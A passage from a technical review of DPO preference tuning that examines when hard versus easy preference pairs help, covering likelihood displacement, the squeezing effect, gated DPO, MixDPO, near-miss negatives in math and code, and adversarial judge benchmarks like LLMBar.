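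Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high CHES scores, and training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented this drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response, also prevented it, but filtering led to more refusals than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but with more than that, the refusal rate fell again.

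The same remedy did not help in general conversation. Pang and colleagues used CHES scores to filter UltraFeedback for Llama 3 8B. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.4% when they trained on all the pairs, 8.1% when they kept 90% of them and 6.2% when they kept half. Three modified losses designed to protect the chosen response scored between 4.3% and 4.6%. Some of these methods might have done better with different settings, but the results do not suggest that displacement was limiting DPO's performance.

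Pairs with a narrow score gap may not contain the most similar responses. When Pang and colleagues measured similarity with a separate embedding model, pairs with narrower score gaps had less similar responses on average. They suspect that this reflects a limitation of the embedding model. Another explanation could be that two equally good answers can take quite different approaches, while a bad answer may differ from a good one in a single number.

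Training on other pairs can also make a chosen response less likely. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely. One step on a whole dataset made many chosen responses less likely, which they attribute to similarities between responses in different pairs. The single-pair result does not necessarily conflict with the single-prompt experiments, which followed the model for many steps. In a run that Jian and colleagues tracked, the chosen responses gained probability at first and lost it later.

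### Probability that collects on likely outputs

A rejected response can also lower the chosen one without resembling it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. It arises from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. If training pushes down a rejected token $r$ with step size $\eta$, the scores change by

$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1-p_r), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

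where $p$ is a token's probability before the step. The most likely token receives the largest boost. With a step size of 3, a rejected token that started at 1% has the following effect.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 80% | +2.40 | 96.9% |
| Second | 15% | +0.45 | 2.6% |
| Third | 4% | +0.12 | 0.5% |
| Rejected | 1% | −2.97 | 0.006% |

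The rejected token had a probability of only 1%, yet the most likely token gained 17 percentage points, almost all from the second and third tokens. If one of these belonged to the chosen response, it would lose probability unless the upward push from the chosen half of the pair made up for it. The downward push on the rejected token also does not weaken as the token becomes rarer, because $1-p_r$ stays close to 1, so only DPO's gradient weight reduces it.

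Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of response while training Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all lost probability. To find out where it went, they measured the total log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response, which rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. A model that puts this much more probability on tokens that were already likely may start to repeat phrases.

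The favoured output need not be good. Jian and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on five correct and five incorrect answers to "11 × 12 = ?". Training made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the model's original top answer, which was in neither group.

As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer so unlikely. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against the ordinary model. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

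### Gating the push on rejected responses

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the downward push once a rejected response has become unlikely. Their loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - q\,g_l)\big), \qquad q = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s-\tau)\big)$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are again the two responses' gains in log-probability over the reference model. The gate $q$ depends on $s$, the average probability of the rejected response's tokens (a geometric mean). With their settings of $\alpha = 50$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the gate is 0.99 at an average probability of 0.2, one half at 0.1 and 0.02 at 0.02. A second version uses the probability of the response's least likely tokens instead, and its gate never falls below 0.44.

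The gate also sustains the gradient on the chosen response. Suppose beta is 0.1, the chosen response has lost 10 nats and the rejected one has lost 30. Under DPO, the margin is 2, so both responses have a weight of 0.12. With a gate of 0.1, the margin becomes −0.7, so the weight on the chosen response rises to 0.67 and the weight on the rejected one falls to 0.067.

The next table shows changes in log-probability, in nats, for Pythia 410M trained on HH-RLHF.

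| Method | Growth in gap | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gated DPO, average probability | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, least likely tokens | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

DPO produced the widest gap between chosen and rejected responses, but only by lowering the probability of the rejected responses much more than that of the chosen ones. Gating reduced the growth in the gap by about 40% but nearly stopped the collapse of unrelated text. The chosen responses also gained probability under gated DPO in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

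It is less certain that gating produces better answers. Models trained with gating won 52% to 69% of comparisons with their ungated versions, but the test used only 30 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Mouiche and Bahi also did not compare easy pairs with hard ones.

Squeezing may be worse with easy pairs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns a low probability. A hard pair whose rejected response is still probable should cause less squeezing.

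But squeezing also needs a large gradient weight, and an easy pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows. The riskiest pairs are probably those in which *both* responses are unlikely and the model cannot separate them. UltraFeedback could contain many of these, since other models wrote its responses. Nobody has measured whether these pairs account for the harm.

### Pairs beyond the model's ability

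Gao and colleagues found that larger models can use more of the hard pairs. This fits their explanation that limited capacity causes the harm, but does not establish it. Larger models also know more, learn at a different rate and start with different probabilities for the same responses, and any of these differences could change which pairs help.

Other results count against the capacity explanation if "capacity" means the ability to fit the training data. The 3-billion-parameter model in *Less is More* easily fit the pairs that harmed it most. Razin and colleagues also produced displacement in an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on a single prompt with one-token answers, which cannot have strained its capacity.

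Model size does not predict squeezing well either. Mouiche and Bahi trained two 7-billion-parameter models on HH-RLHF with ordinary DPO. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 6.24 nats in Qwen 1.5 but only 0.06 in LLaMA.

A lack of knowledge is a more plausible limit. A model that cannot read Japanese cannot learn from one pair why a translation is better, so it may learn something superficial, such as a preference for the longer answer. Researchers could test this by training models of several sizes on the same hard pairs for the same number of steps, then checking whether the harm is concentrated in tasks each model could not already do.

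### Training hard pairs with SFT

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, keeps the hard pairs but changes their loss. It sorts the pairs by score gap and runs DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5, from easiest to hardest. It then runs SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs and ignores the rejected responses.

The table compares it with ordinary DPO and Selective DPO, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In the Arena-Hard figures, a tie counts as half a win.

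| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 15.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 20.5% |

MixDPO did best on every measure except Arena-Hard with Llama, where it did worse than both other methods. It also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen 2.5 7B and with Llama 3 8B Instruct. With Llama, the length-controlled win rate rose from 19.5% to 29.5%. Part of MixDPO's lead may come from tuning, because Pang and colleagues tuned its learning rate, whereas other researchers had trained and released most of the competing models in the main comparison.

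A fairer test of the hard pairs compares MixDPO with a run that is identical through the DPO stage but then stops, discarding the hard pairs. Pang and colleagues report that the final SFT stage clearly raised the length-controlled win rate without substantially reducing the raw one. This suggests that the model wrote shorter answers of similar quality, and they credit SFT with counteracting DPO's tendency towards long responses.

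The benefit depends heavily on which pairs receive SFT. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 cut Llama's length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5, which moves about half the dataset to SFT, the rate fell to 3.8%, almost exactly what it was before preference tuning. In another run, Pang and colleagues swapped the treatment of the hardest tenth of the pairs and the next hardest tenth, using DPO on the hardest and SFT on the others. The win rate was 8.7%, slightly below that of ordinary DPO. Because the treatment of both groups changed, either change could have caused the drop.

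The measure of difficulty also mattered. Using a reward model's score gap instead of the original ratings gave Llama 3 8B a length-controlled rate of 7.1%, also below DPO's. But with the Instruct version, the two kinds of score worked about equally well.

If the gain is real, the useful part of a very close pair is probably the text of a good response, not the comparison. When a judge scores two responses 4.5 and 4.25, the label is weak evidence of which one people would prefer, but either could be worth imitating. A wrong label also does less harm under SFT, because the model imitates a slightly worse response instead of lowering the probability of a better one. SFT also avoids the main cause of both displacement and squeezing, because it doesn't push down the rejected response. Since SFT reduces all of these problems at once, MixDPO's results cannot show which of them made DPO on hard pairs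 harmful.

Two more runs would test this interpretation. One would apply the final SFT stage to the *rejected* responses of the same 7,387 pairs, which should work nearly as well if the comparison carries almost no information. The other would use the same number of chosen responses from easy pairs, to show whether the hard pairs contribute anything that a short round of SFT on other good answers would not.

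## When do hard pairs help, and why do the studies disagree?

Hard pairs help most clearly in mathematics, when the rejected solution contains a small error and an answer key confirms which solution is right. In general conversation, the main evidence for hard pairs comes from Qi and colleagues, who found that training on the hardest pairs beat training on random ones by about one percentage point. The studies disagree partly because "hard" can mean either that two responses are about equally good or that they look alike but one is wrong.

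### The hardest tenth of the data

Qi and colleagues computed implicit margins with a Llama 3 8B model already trained with DPO, then kept the 10% of pairs in each dataset with the lowest margins. They used these pairs to train a reward model based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and to tune Tülu 3 8B with DPO. The datasets were UltraFeedback, Skywork, SHP (385,000 human comparisons) and RLHFlow (100,000 synthetic pairs).

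The first table shows the reward models' accuracy on two parts of RewardBench. Chat-Hard includes pairs designed to mislead a superficial judge, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code.

| Dataset | Chat-Hard: hardest tenth | Random tenth | All pairs | Reasoning: hardest tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 63.4% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 77.9% | 64.3% | 68.9% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 83.5% |
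| UltraFeedback | 64.3% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 71.0% | 69.4% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

For all four datasets, training on the hardest tenth of the pairs gave a higher Chat-Hard score than training on a random tenth, by up to 13.6 points. On Reasoning, it gave a lower score for three of the four. The largest drop compared with training on all the pairs was on Skywork, from 83.5% to 61.4%. Most of that drop came from using fewer pairs, because a random tenth also reached only 63.4%. On RewardBench overall, training on all the pairs gave a higher score than training on the hardest tenth for every dataset except SHP.

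The second table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. The "wide margins" column gives results for a rival method that favours easy pairs.

| Dataset | Hardest tenth | Random tenth | Wide margins, one tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
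| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

On Skywork, the hardest tenth of the pairs beat the full dataset by 2.4 points, but a random tenth also beat it, by 1.5. Across the four datasets, the hardest pairs beat random pairs by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Each of these four gaps is smaller than the standard error of a single win rate, about 1.4 points, although the hardest pairs did better on every dataset.

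The rival method that Qi and colleagues tested never beat random selection, which seems to contradict the studies that favour easy pairs. Qi and colleagues credit the method to Gao and colleagues but describe it as choosing pairs with wide policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty. Gao and colleagues' published method, Selective DPO, chooses pairs by validation loss, so this was probably not a fair test of it.

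Length explains part of the advantage of the hardest pairs. The implicit margin is a sum over tokens, so long responses tend to have more extreme margins, and the selected Skywork responses were about 7% longer than average. A reward model trained on the longest tenth of Skywork scored 73.0% on RewardBench overall, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 75.9% for the hardest, so choosing long pairs gave a little over a quarter of the gain from choosing the hardest ones. When Qi and colleagues divided each response's implicit reward by its length before ranking the pairs, the score fell to 74.2%.

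### Does a small margin mean a large gradient?

Qi and colleagues justify their method by arguing that pairs with small margins give the strongest training signal, because a pair's weight in the DPO gradient shrinks as its margin grows. But that weight depends on the margin under the model being trained, and they took their margins from another model. Tülu started with a margin of zero on every pair, so the selected and discarded pairs began with the same weight.

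A weaker version of the argument could still hold if Tülu was also slow to separate the pairs that were hard for the first model, because those pairs would have kept their weight for longer. Gao and colleagues did find that different models learn pairs in a similar order. Qi and colleagues also repeated the selection on Skywork with margins from Gemma 2 and Tülu 3 models, and the resulting reward models scored 74.9% and 75.0% overall, well above random selection. But keeping that weight helps only if the label is right, and mislabelled pairs keep their weight longest.

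The ranking also does not select the pairs that the argument describes. Qi and colleagues present small-margin pairs as boundary cases, where the model scores the two responses almost equally. But they rank by the signed margin, so a pair at −3 comes before a pair at 0.1. A pair at −3 is far from the boundary, because the model gives the recorded label a probability of only 5%. If the model misorders more than a tenth of the dataset, every selected pair has a negative margin. That much misordering is likely, given the 20–30% disagreement with recorded labels that Djuhera and colleagues measured. Ranking by the margin's absolute value, as Huang and colleagues do, would select the pairs closest to the boundary.

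A test with different cut-offs suggests that the very hardest pairs are harmful. Reward models trained on the hardest 5%, 10% and 15% of SHP scored 62.8%, 70.6% and 71.1%, compared with 70.1% for the full dataset. The poor result at 5% is hard to explain by a shortage of data, because that subset still has about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as a tenth of Skywork. But the test did not include a random 5% for comparison.

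The low score at 5% fits *Less is More*, which found that training on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins (about 3% of the dataset) gave a much worse model than training on random pairs. A larger selection also includes pairs with less negative margins, whose benefit may outweigh the harm from the worst ones.

### Near-miss errors in mathematics

In mathematics, researchers can make pairs hard without making the labels doubtful. *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) gives the example of John, who buys four notebooks at $3 each, gets a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The chosen solution subtracts the discounted price of $10.80 from $20 and gets $9.20 in change. The rejected solution also calculates $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 and gets $8.

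To find such pairs, they wrote a program that compares a solution with a reference answer and scores it for six kinds of error, including missing steps, contradictions and wrong formulas. They started with about 600,000 solutions and discarded those that were almost perfect or completely off track. They then formed about 10,000 pairs whose rejected solutions had moderate error scores, between 0.3 and 0.7.

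They compared DPO on these pairs with DPO on random pairs of right and wrong solutions, using three 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same number of training steps. Each result averages three to five runs.

| Starting model | Test | Before DPO | Random pairs | Near-miss pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | MATH | 55.3% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
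| Qwen2.5 after SFT on mathematics | MATH | 65.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 after SFT on mathematics | GSM8K | 76.3% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct | MATH | 76.2% | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

Near-miss pairs beat random pairs by 1.6 to 3.0 points in every row, well beyond the variation between runs. But besides changing the rejected solutions, Lu and colleagues checked the reasoning in the chosen ones and gave some pairs up to four times the weight of others. Higher-quality chosen solutions could account for part of the gain, especially on MATH, where random pairs made all three models worse.

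Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, isolate the rejected solution more cleanly. Their method, PACE, has the model attempt each problem twice. If one attempt is right and the other wrong, the two form a pair. If both are wrong, the model sees one of its failed attempts and the correct answer, and writes a corrected solution. PACE then removes the final answer from the correction and has the model finish it. If the model reaches the right answer again, the correction becomes the chosen response and the failed attempt the rejected one. The two are usually very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 between their embeddings.

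They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over four rounds and averaged its accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9% |
| DPO, best of two attempts, no corrections | 21.7% |
| DPO with corrections (PACE) | 22.2% |
| PACE with random rejected solutions | 19.8% |
| SFT on the corrected solutions only | 11.0% |

Replacing the model's own near-misses with random rejected solutions lowered the score by 2.4 points, which supports the finding of Lu and colleagues. The corrections added only 0.5 points over DPO trained on ordinary right and wrong attempts, no more than the variation between runs.

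SFT on the corrected solutions left the model much worse than before training, so the comparison within each pair was essential here. Pang and colleagues found the opposite with close pairs in UltraFeedback, where SFT on the chosen responses seemed to work better than preference tuning.

### Code completion, where DPO failed

Hard negatives with reliable labels do not always make DPO work. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) studied code completion in which the model fills a gap in the middle of a file. The chosen response was the line a developer had written. The rejected one came from a strong model told to make a plausible mistake, such as calling a method or importing a package that does not exist.

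The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on about 100,000 pairs with three objectives. SFT used only the chosen lines, while DPO and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) used both sides of each pair. ORPO adds a comparison between the two responses to the ordinary SFT loss. The table shows how often the model reproduced the developer's code exactly on Delulu, a benchmark from the same researchers with the same kinds of mistake. The "trimmed" columns score each answer after cutting it to the number of lines in the correct one.

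| Training | 3B | 3B, trimmed | 7B | 7B, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 52.0% | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| DPO | 13.3% | 16.9% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 59.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Erfanian and colleagues attribute the collapse under DPO to the model not stopping at the end of the gap. On Delulu, this can explain only a small part of the collapse, because trimming the extra lines raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 1.6 points and still left it 36 points behind SFT.

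Likelihood displacement is a more likely cause. In many of these pairs, the two lines differ by a single name, so training the model away from the wrong line can easily lower the probability of the right one too. ORPO's SFT term directly raises the probability of the right line, and a similar term prevented displacement in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. Measuring the log-probabilities of the right lines during training would show whether displacement occurred. An unsuitable learning rate could also ruin a DPO run.

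SFT did not use the hard negatives, so its success is not evidence that they helped. ORPO used them and scored only 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than SFT.

SFT probably had opposite results in mathematics and code for two reasons. First, the chosen lines of code came from human developers and gave the model new information, whereas the corrected mathematics solutions came from the model itself. Second, the code test required an exact match, so the model had to give one particular line a high probability, which SFT trains directly and DPO does not. The mathematics test accepted any solution that reached the right answer, so a model could improve even if the chosen text became less probable.

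Erfanian and colleagues also tested whether hard examples are better for SFT. They rated the difficulty of each mistaken line by how many of three judge models failed to detect the mistake. Training on 5,000 easy, medium or hard examples gave scores of 32.7%, 37.4% and 37.7% on Delulu, respectively. With about 16,600 examples per group, the difference fell below one point.

These scores only weakly support choosing hard examples. All three are below the 42.9% the model scored without training. A separate run on 5,000 examples from the whole range of difficulty scored 18.7%, far below even the easy group, though it should have scored somewhere between the groups. Some other difference between the runs evidently mattered more than difficulty.

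### What a verified label changes

A judge comparing the two notebook solutions for overall quality might score them 9 and 8, because most of the working is correct in both, and a small scoring error could reverse that order. Checking them against an answer key shows that one is right and the other is wrong. The pair is still hard because the texts are similar, but with the key its label is as reliable as an easy pair's.

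Similar text can then help, because the shared opening cancels out and more of the update goes to the step where the solutions diverge. Two unrelated solutions may also differ in length, layout and method, and the model can learn any of these differences instead of the error. But the code results show that if the rejected response is similar enough to the chosen one, training can lower the chosen response's probability too.

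A verified answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. Rao and colleagues asked human experts to check solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts found that 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong when the model had needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, and 49% were wrong when it had needed five to eight. Two judge models marked far fewer as wrong, at most 24.4% even in the hardest group.

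The reason follows from Bayes' rule. If a share $\alpha$ of the model's solutions is truly correct and the verifier accepts a share $\epsilon$ of the incorrect ones, the chance that an accepted solution is wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

If a wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing the check ($\epsilon = 0.1$), then 9% of passing answers are wrong when the model solves half its attempts, and 66% are wrong when it solves one in twenty. Sampling answers to a difficult problem until one passes is therefore a poor way to find a chosen response.

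Rao and colleagues also replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0" and trained Llama again.

| Method | Noisy problems where a solution matched the wrong answer | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 attempts | 4.3% | 20.0% | 12.7% |
| DPO, 16 attempts | 28.1% | 19.5% | 19.1% |
| PACE | 4.9% | 18.3% | 20.4% |

PACE was the only method that improved between the first and last rounds. Wrong labels do not fully explain this, because DPO with two attempts rarely matched a false answer and still declined the most. Rao and colleagues attribute that decline to the small number of usable pairs, but the same method worked well with clean answers and only slightly more pairs.

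### Raising the minimum score gap

Tsai and colleagues tested the other meaning of "hard" by varying the minimum score gap for a pair to enter the training data. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with three rounds of DPO on responses that GPT-4o had scored from 0 to 6. A chosen response needed a score of at least 5. The win rates are against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with GPT-4o also judging.

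| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average score of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% | 42.9% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% | 41.9% |

The number of pairs fell by a factor of 82, but the length-controlled win rate stayed within 2.4 points. Each setting had only one run, and the standard error of a raw win rate was up to 1.9 points, so the small peak at a gap of 3 may be due to chance.

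Adding close pairs to a set of clear ones brought no visible benefit in these results. Every setting also included the pairs with the widest gaps, so the effect of close pairs on their own remains untested. The results also don't separate the effect of the gap from that of the amount of data. The 1,815 pairs fill only 57 batches, while the larger sets allowed up to 2,000 training steps per round. Training on a random 1,815 pairs from the largest set would have controlled for this difference.

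In another experiment, Tsai and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt, which raised the number of pairs from 6,733 to 68,819 while the average scores of chosen and rejected responses stayed almost the same. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 43.9% to 46.0% with no upward trend, so a tenfold increase in data made little difference. The two experiments used different training scripts, so their win rates are not comparable. But if the amount of data also made little difference in the gap experiment, the gap itself probably had little effect, because a large effect would have been visible in the win rates.

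This fits the finding by Pan and colleagues that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. In the gap experiment, chosen responses averaged between 5.8 and 6.0 at every setting, so the gap widened only because the rejected responses got worse.

### Bad, but not the worst

A useful rejected response may fall between a near-tie with the chosen response and an obvious failure. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled many responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and compared pairs from seven points in the score range. The best rejected response usually scored about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than being the lowest-scoring one.

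Whether the rejected response is the worst or only moderately bad matters only when there are many responses to choose from. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five responses is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is not extreme. The worst of 200 is about 2.7 below and may be gibberish or off topic. Most experiments that pair the best response with the worst use four or five responses, so the ones they reject are already only moderately bad.

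Lu and colleagues likewise excluded hopelessly wrong solutions. But Tsai and colleagues found no clear harm from very poor rejected responses, even when their average score was 0.92 out of 6. A rejected response can also be too good, as Pan and colleagues found when they used the second-best response as the rejected one instead of the worst.

*DCRM* (2025) also measures the distance between the responses. Its distance-calibrated reward margin is high when the two responses differ greatly in reward but little in text and in the probabilities the model assigns them. The notebook pair would score high if the reward came from an answer key, because one step separates the right answer from the wrong one. Two unrelated essays of similar quality would score low. Across several common types of preference dataset, the paper found that a higher average margin generally went with better results after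 training.

This measure shows how wide score gaps and near-miss errors can both be useful, since each gives the model a clear difference in quality. A near-miss also removes irrelevant differences. But the measure counts similarity as a benefit, so a pair could score highly and still cause displacement. The code pairs, whose two lines can differ by only one wrong name, are an example.

### Does the best choice depend on the amount of data?

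In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) proposed a general rule of keeping hard training examples when data are plentiful and easy ones when data are scarce. A model has to learn the broad pattern first, but once it has seen many examples, the easy ones repeat what it has already learned and only the hard ones refine the boundary between categories. They derived the rule for a simple classifier and found support for it in image recognition.

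The rule could explain why easy pairs work better in small subsets, if it carries over to preference pairs. The results of Qi and colleagues are slight evidence that it does. In length-controlled win rate, the hardest tenth's advantage over a random tenth grew with the size of the selection, from 0.9 points for 6,100 UltraFeedback pairs to 1.3 points for 38,500 SHP pairs. But the pattern disappears in the raw win rates, where UltraFeedback had the largest advantage, at 2.0 points.

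The code experiments point the opposite way, since hard examples had an advantage with 5,000 examples per group but almost none with 16,600. The rule also depends on correct labels, but a larger preference dataset usually contains more mislabelled pairs, and selecting the hardest pairs picks up the mislabelled ones.

"Plentiful" is also difficult to define for a model that has already been through pre-training and SFT. A thousand pairs may be plenty to teach a tone the model can already produce, but far too few to teach it a new area of mathematics. The rule is therefore a hypothesis for preference tuning. A direct test would be to train models on easy, random and hard subsets of several sizes, all drawn from one dataset with reliable labels.

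### Reconciling the results

The table compares the main experiments. The last column shows which pairs gave the better model. The comparison is with random or easier pairs unless the column states otherwise.

| Study | Meaning of "hard" | Source of labels | Pairs used for training | Model size | Objective | Test | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Small score gap | GPT-4 | 5,000 | 8B | DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Easy |
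| *Less is More*, UltraFeedback | Low score gap or implicit margin | GPT-4 | 2,000 | 3B | DPO | AlpacaEval | Easy |
| Gao and colleagues | High validation loss | GPT-4 | About 30,000 | 7–9B | DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Easy, compared with all pairs |
| Qi and colleagues | Low signed implicit margin | People or automatic scoring | 6,100–38,500 | 8B | DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Hard, by about 1 point |
| Qi and colleagues | Low signed implicit margin | People or automatic scoring | 6,100–38,500 | 2B | Reward model | RewardBench | Hard on Chat-Hard, usually random on Reasoning |
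| Tsai and colleagues | Small score gap | GPT-4o | 1,815–148,764 | 8B | DPO in rounds | AlpacaEval 2 prompts | No clear difference |
| Lu and colleagues | Near-miss error | Answer check and error scores | About 10,000 | 1.5B | Weighted DPO | MATH, GSM8K | Hard |
| Rao and colleagues | Near-miss error | Answer key | About 6,200 | 8B | DPO in rounds | Five mathematics tests | Hard |
| Erfanian and colleagues | Plausible mistake in code | Developer's own code | About 100,000 | 3B and 7B | SFT, DPO, ORPO | Exact match | No easy-pair comparison; DPO failed, SFT and ORPO worked |

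The results divide most clearly by the source of the labels. In both experiments where hard pairs did substantially better under DPO, the labels came from checking answers against a reference. Where GPT-4 supplied the labels, easy pairs usually did better. But all the checked labels come from mathematics and code, so the advantage might be due to the subject rather than the labels. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs did better even when the reward model that labeled the pairs also served as the standard of truth, which suggests that reliable labels are not enough to give hard pairs an advantage when the two responses are nearly equal in quality.

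Neither model size nor the number of pairs explains why the studies disagree. Hard pairs helped models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and easy pairs helped models with 3 to 9 billion. The choice of test matters more. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models, one selection of pairs raised accuracy on Chat-Hard and lowered it on Reasoning.

Training settings can also affect results more than the choice of pairs. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates in each experiment, and the win rate against an older GPT-4 model differed by 5 to 10 points between the two rates, several times the largest difference in their gap experiment. A learning rate that suits one group of pairs may be too high for another, so comparing them at a single rate can favour either group.

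The conflict between *Less is More* and Qi and colleagues is the hardest to explain. Both selected the UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest signed implicit margins and trained with DPO, yet the selected pairs did far worse than random ones in *Less is More* and slightly better in Qi and colleagues' study. The studies differed in the model used to compute the margins, the model trained, and the cut-off. Running both selections on the same model would show which of these differences is responsible.

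## How do tuning pipelines treat hard cases designed for benchmarks?

Developers treat hard benchmark cases in four main ways: removing them from the training data to keep the test fair, writing new pairs that imitate them, accidentally removing them with filters meant for other purposes, or searching for more of them. Published pipelines do all four, sometimes within one dataset. The choice matters because judge models often rate the wrong response higher in such cases, and when a judge labels training data, the tuned model can learn its mistakes.

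### How to build a misleading pair

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 response pairs for testing judge models. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other does not. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong response tends to look better.

One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right response is just "96". The wrong response explains in full sentences how to find the surface area of any cube and gives the formula $6s^2$, but never works out the answer.

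To make this pair, Zeng and colleagues searched an existing dataset for an instruction similar to the original and found one that asks how to calculate a cube's surface area. They used its stored answer as the wrong response. The right response came from a weak model, LLaMA 7B, which answered the original instruction, so the wrong response was the better written of the two. LLaMA 7B had answered 144, which the researchers corrected by hand.

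They made 134 pairs this way. For another 92, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction, and for 47 it wrote a plausible but unhelpful response directly. The researchers wrote the other 46 themselves. Judges based on ChatGPT then compared the responses in each automatically generated pair eight times, four times in each order. The researchers dropped any pair for which most of the verdicts were right and checked the rest by hand.

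The table shows accuracy on the adversarial pairs and on LLMBar's 100 "natural" pairs, which come from ordinary preference datasets. The human figures are rates of agreement between two experts on a sample of 80 pairs.

| Judge | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0% | 32.0% |
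| Reward model trained on human labels | 70.0% | 38.0% |

The experts agreed on nearly all the adversarial pairs, so these pairs are hard only for a judge that relies on appearance. ChatGPT's score is low partly because the researchers kept the pairs that had fooled it. The best prompt had GPT-4 write its own answer and a list of criteria before judging. This would help with the cube example, because GPT-4's own answer would be 96.

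These judges are now old, but GPT-4 also scored the responses in UltraFeedback.

### Chat-Hard, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench uses adversarial examples from LLMBar, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Qi and colleagues found their clearest gains from hard pairs on RewardBench's Chat-Hard section, which *RM-R1* (2025) lists as having 456 pairs.

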